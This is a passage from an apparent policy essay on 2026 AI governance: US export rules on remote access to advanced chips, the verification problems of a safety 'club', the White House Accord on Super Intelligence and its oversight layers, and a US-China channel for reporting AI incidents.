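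The November rule should produce better records. Exporters will have to keep evidence that foreign data centres check who owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that missing information counts as a warning sign the exporter must resolve before proceeding. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies need no licence to ship advanced chips to their own sites in the five countries where the rule restricts chip exports, but they must report monthly. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

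The records rely on companies to describe their customers truthfully. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. More importantly, the number of chips a country has does not show whether its developers test their models properly.

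To find that out, inspectors would need access to developers' test results, security arrangements and unreleased models. Developers and governments have commercial and military reasons to refuse, especially if the inspectors come from a rival country. Incidents are easier to define, but Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, points out that the United States and China would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

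Some obligations need less inspection. A supplier that hosts its models can see what customers ask them to do, so a club could make a country's access depend on how it responds to misuse the supplier detects. Rules about computing power would also be easier to check than rules about the quality of testing. But an agreement limited to what outsiders can observe might leave out the most important safety work.

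### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

Two agreements from September 2026 directly concern AI safety, but neither makes access conditional on safety. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, maintain an internal team that checks these controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system.

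The accord is a voluntary agreement between companies and one government. A company that ignored it would not lose chips, customers or permission to export. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

The accord addresses a problem that access cannot solve, because it applies to developers in the leading country. American companies that already submitted to audits could more reasonably ask foreign ones to do the same. The signatories also promise to develop common standards, and the text allows for governments to write the measures into law later. If that happened, the United States could require equivalent audits of foreign developers that use American chips or cloud services, and the accord would begin to resemble a club's obligations.

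The agreement with China is looser. After a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and Beijing to AI. Neither mentions chips, models or any penalty for failing to report. In a post before the summit, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

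The talks in November went a little further. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods. Afterwards he announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He insisted that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

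Keeping safety talks separate from the dispute over chips has some advantages. Both countries gain from early warning about a runaway system, and neither gains much by withdrawing from the channel, so this limited agreement may hold without inducements. Triolo thinks it could stay useful when tensions rise if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. If the United States had offered to relax its chip controls in return for safety commitments, a quarrel over chips could also have ended the exchange of warnings.

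The separation also means neither government has asked the other to accept burdensome limits on its developers. McGuire suspects the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
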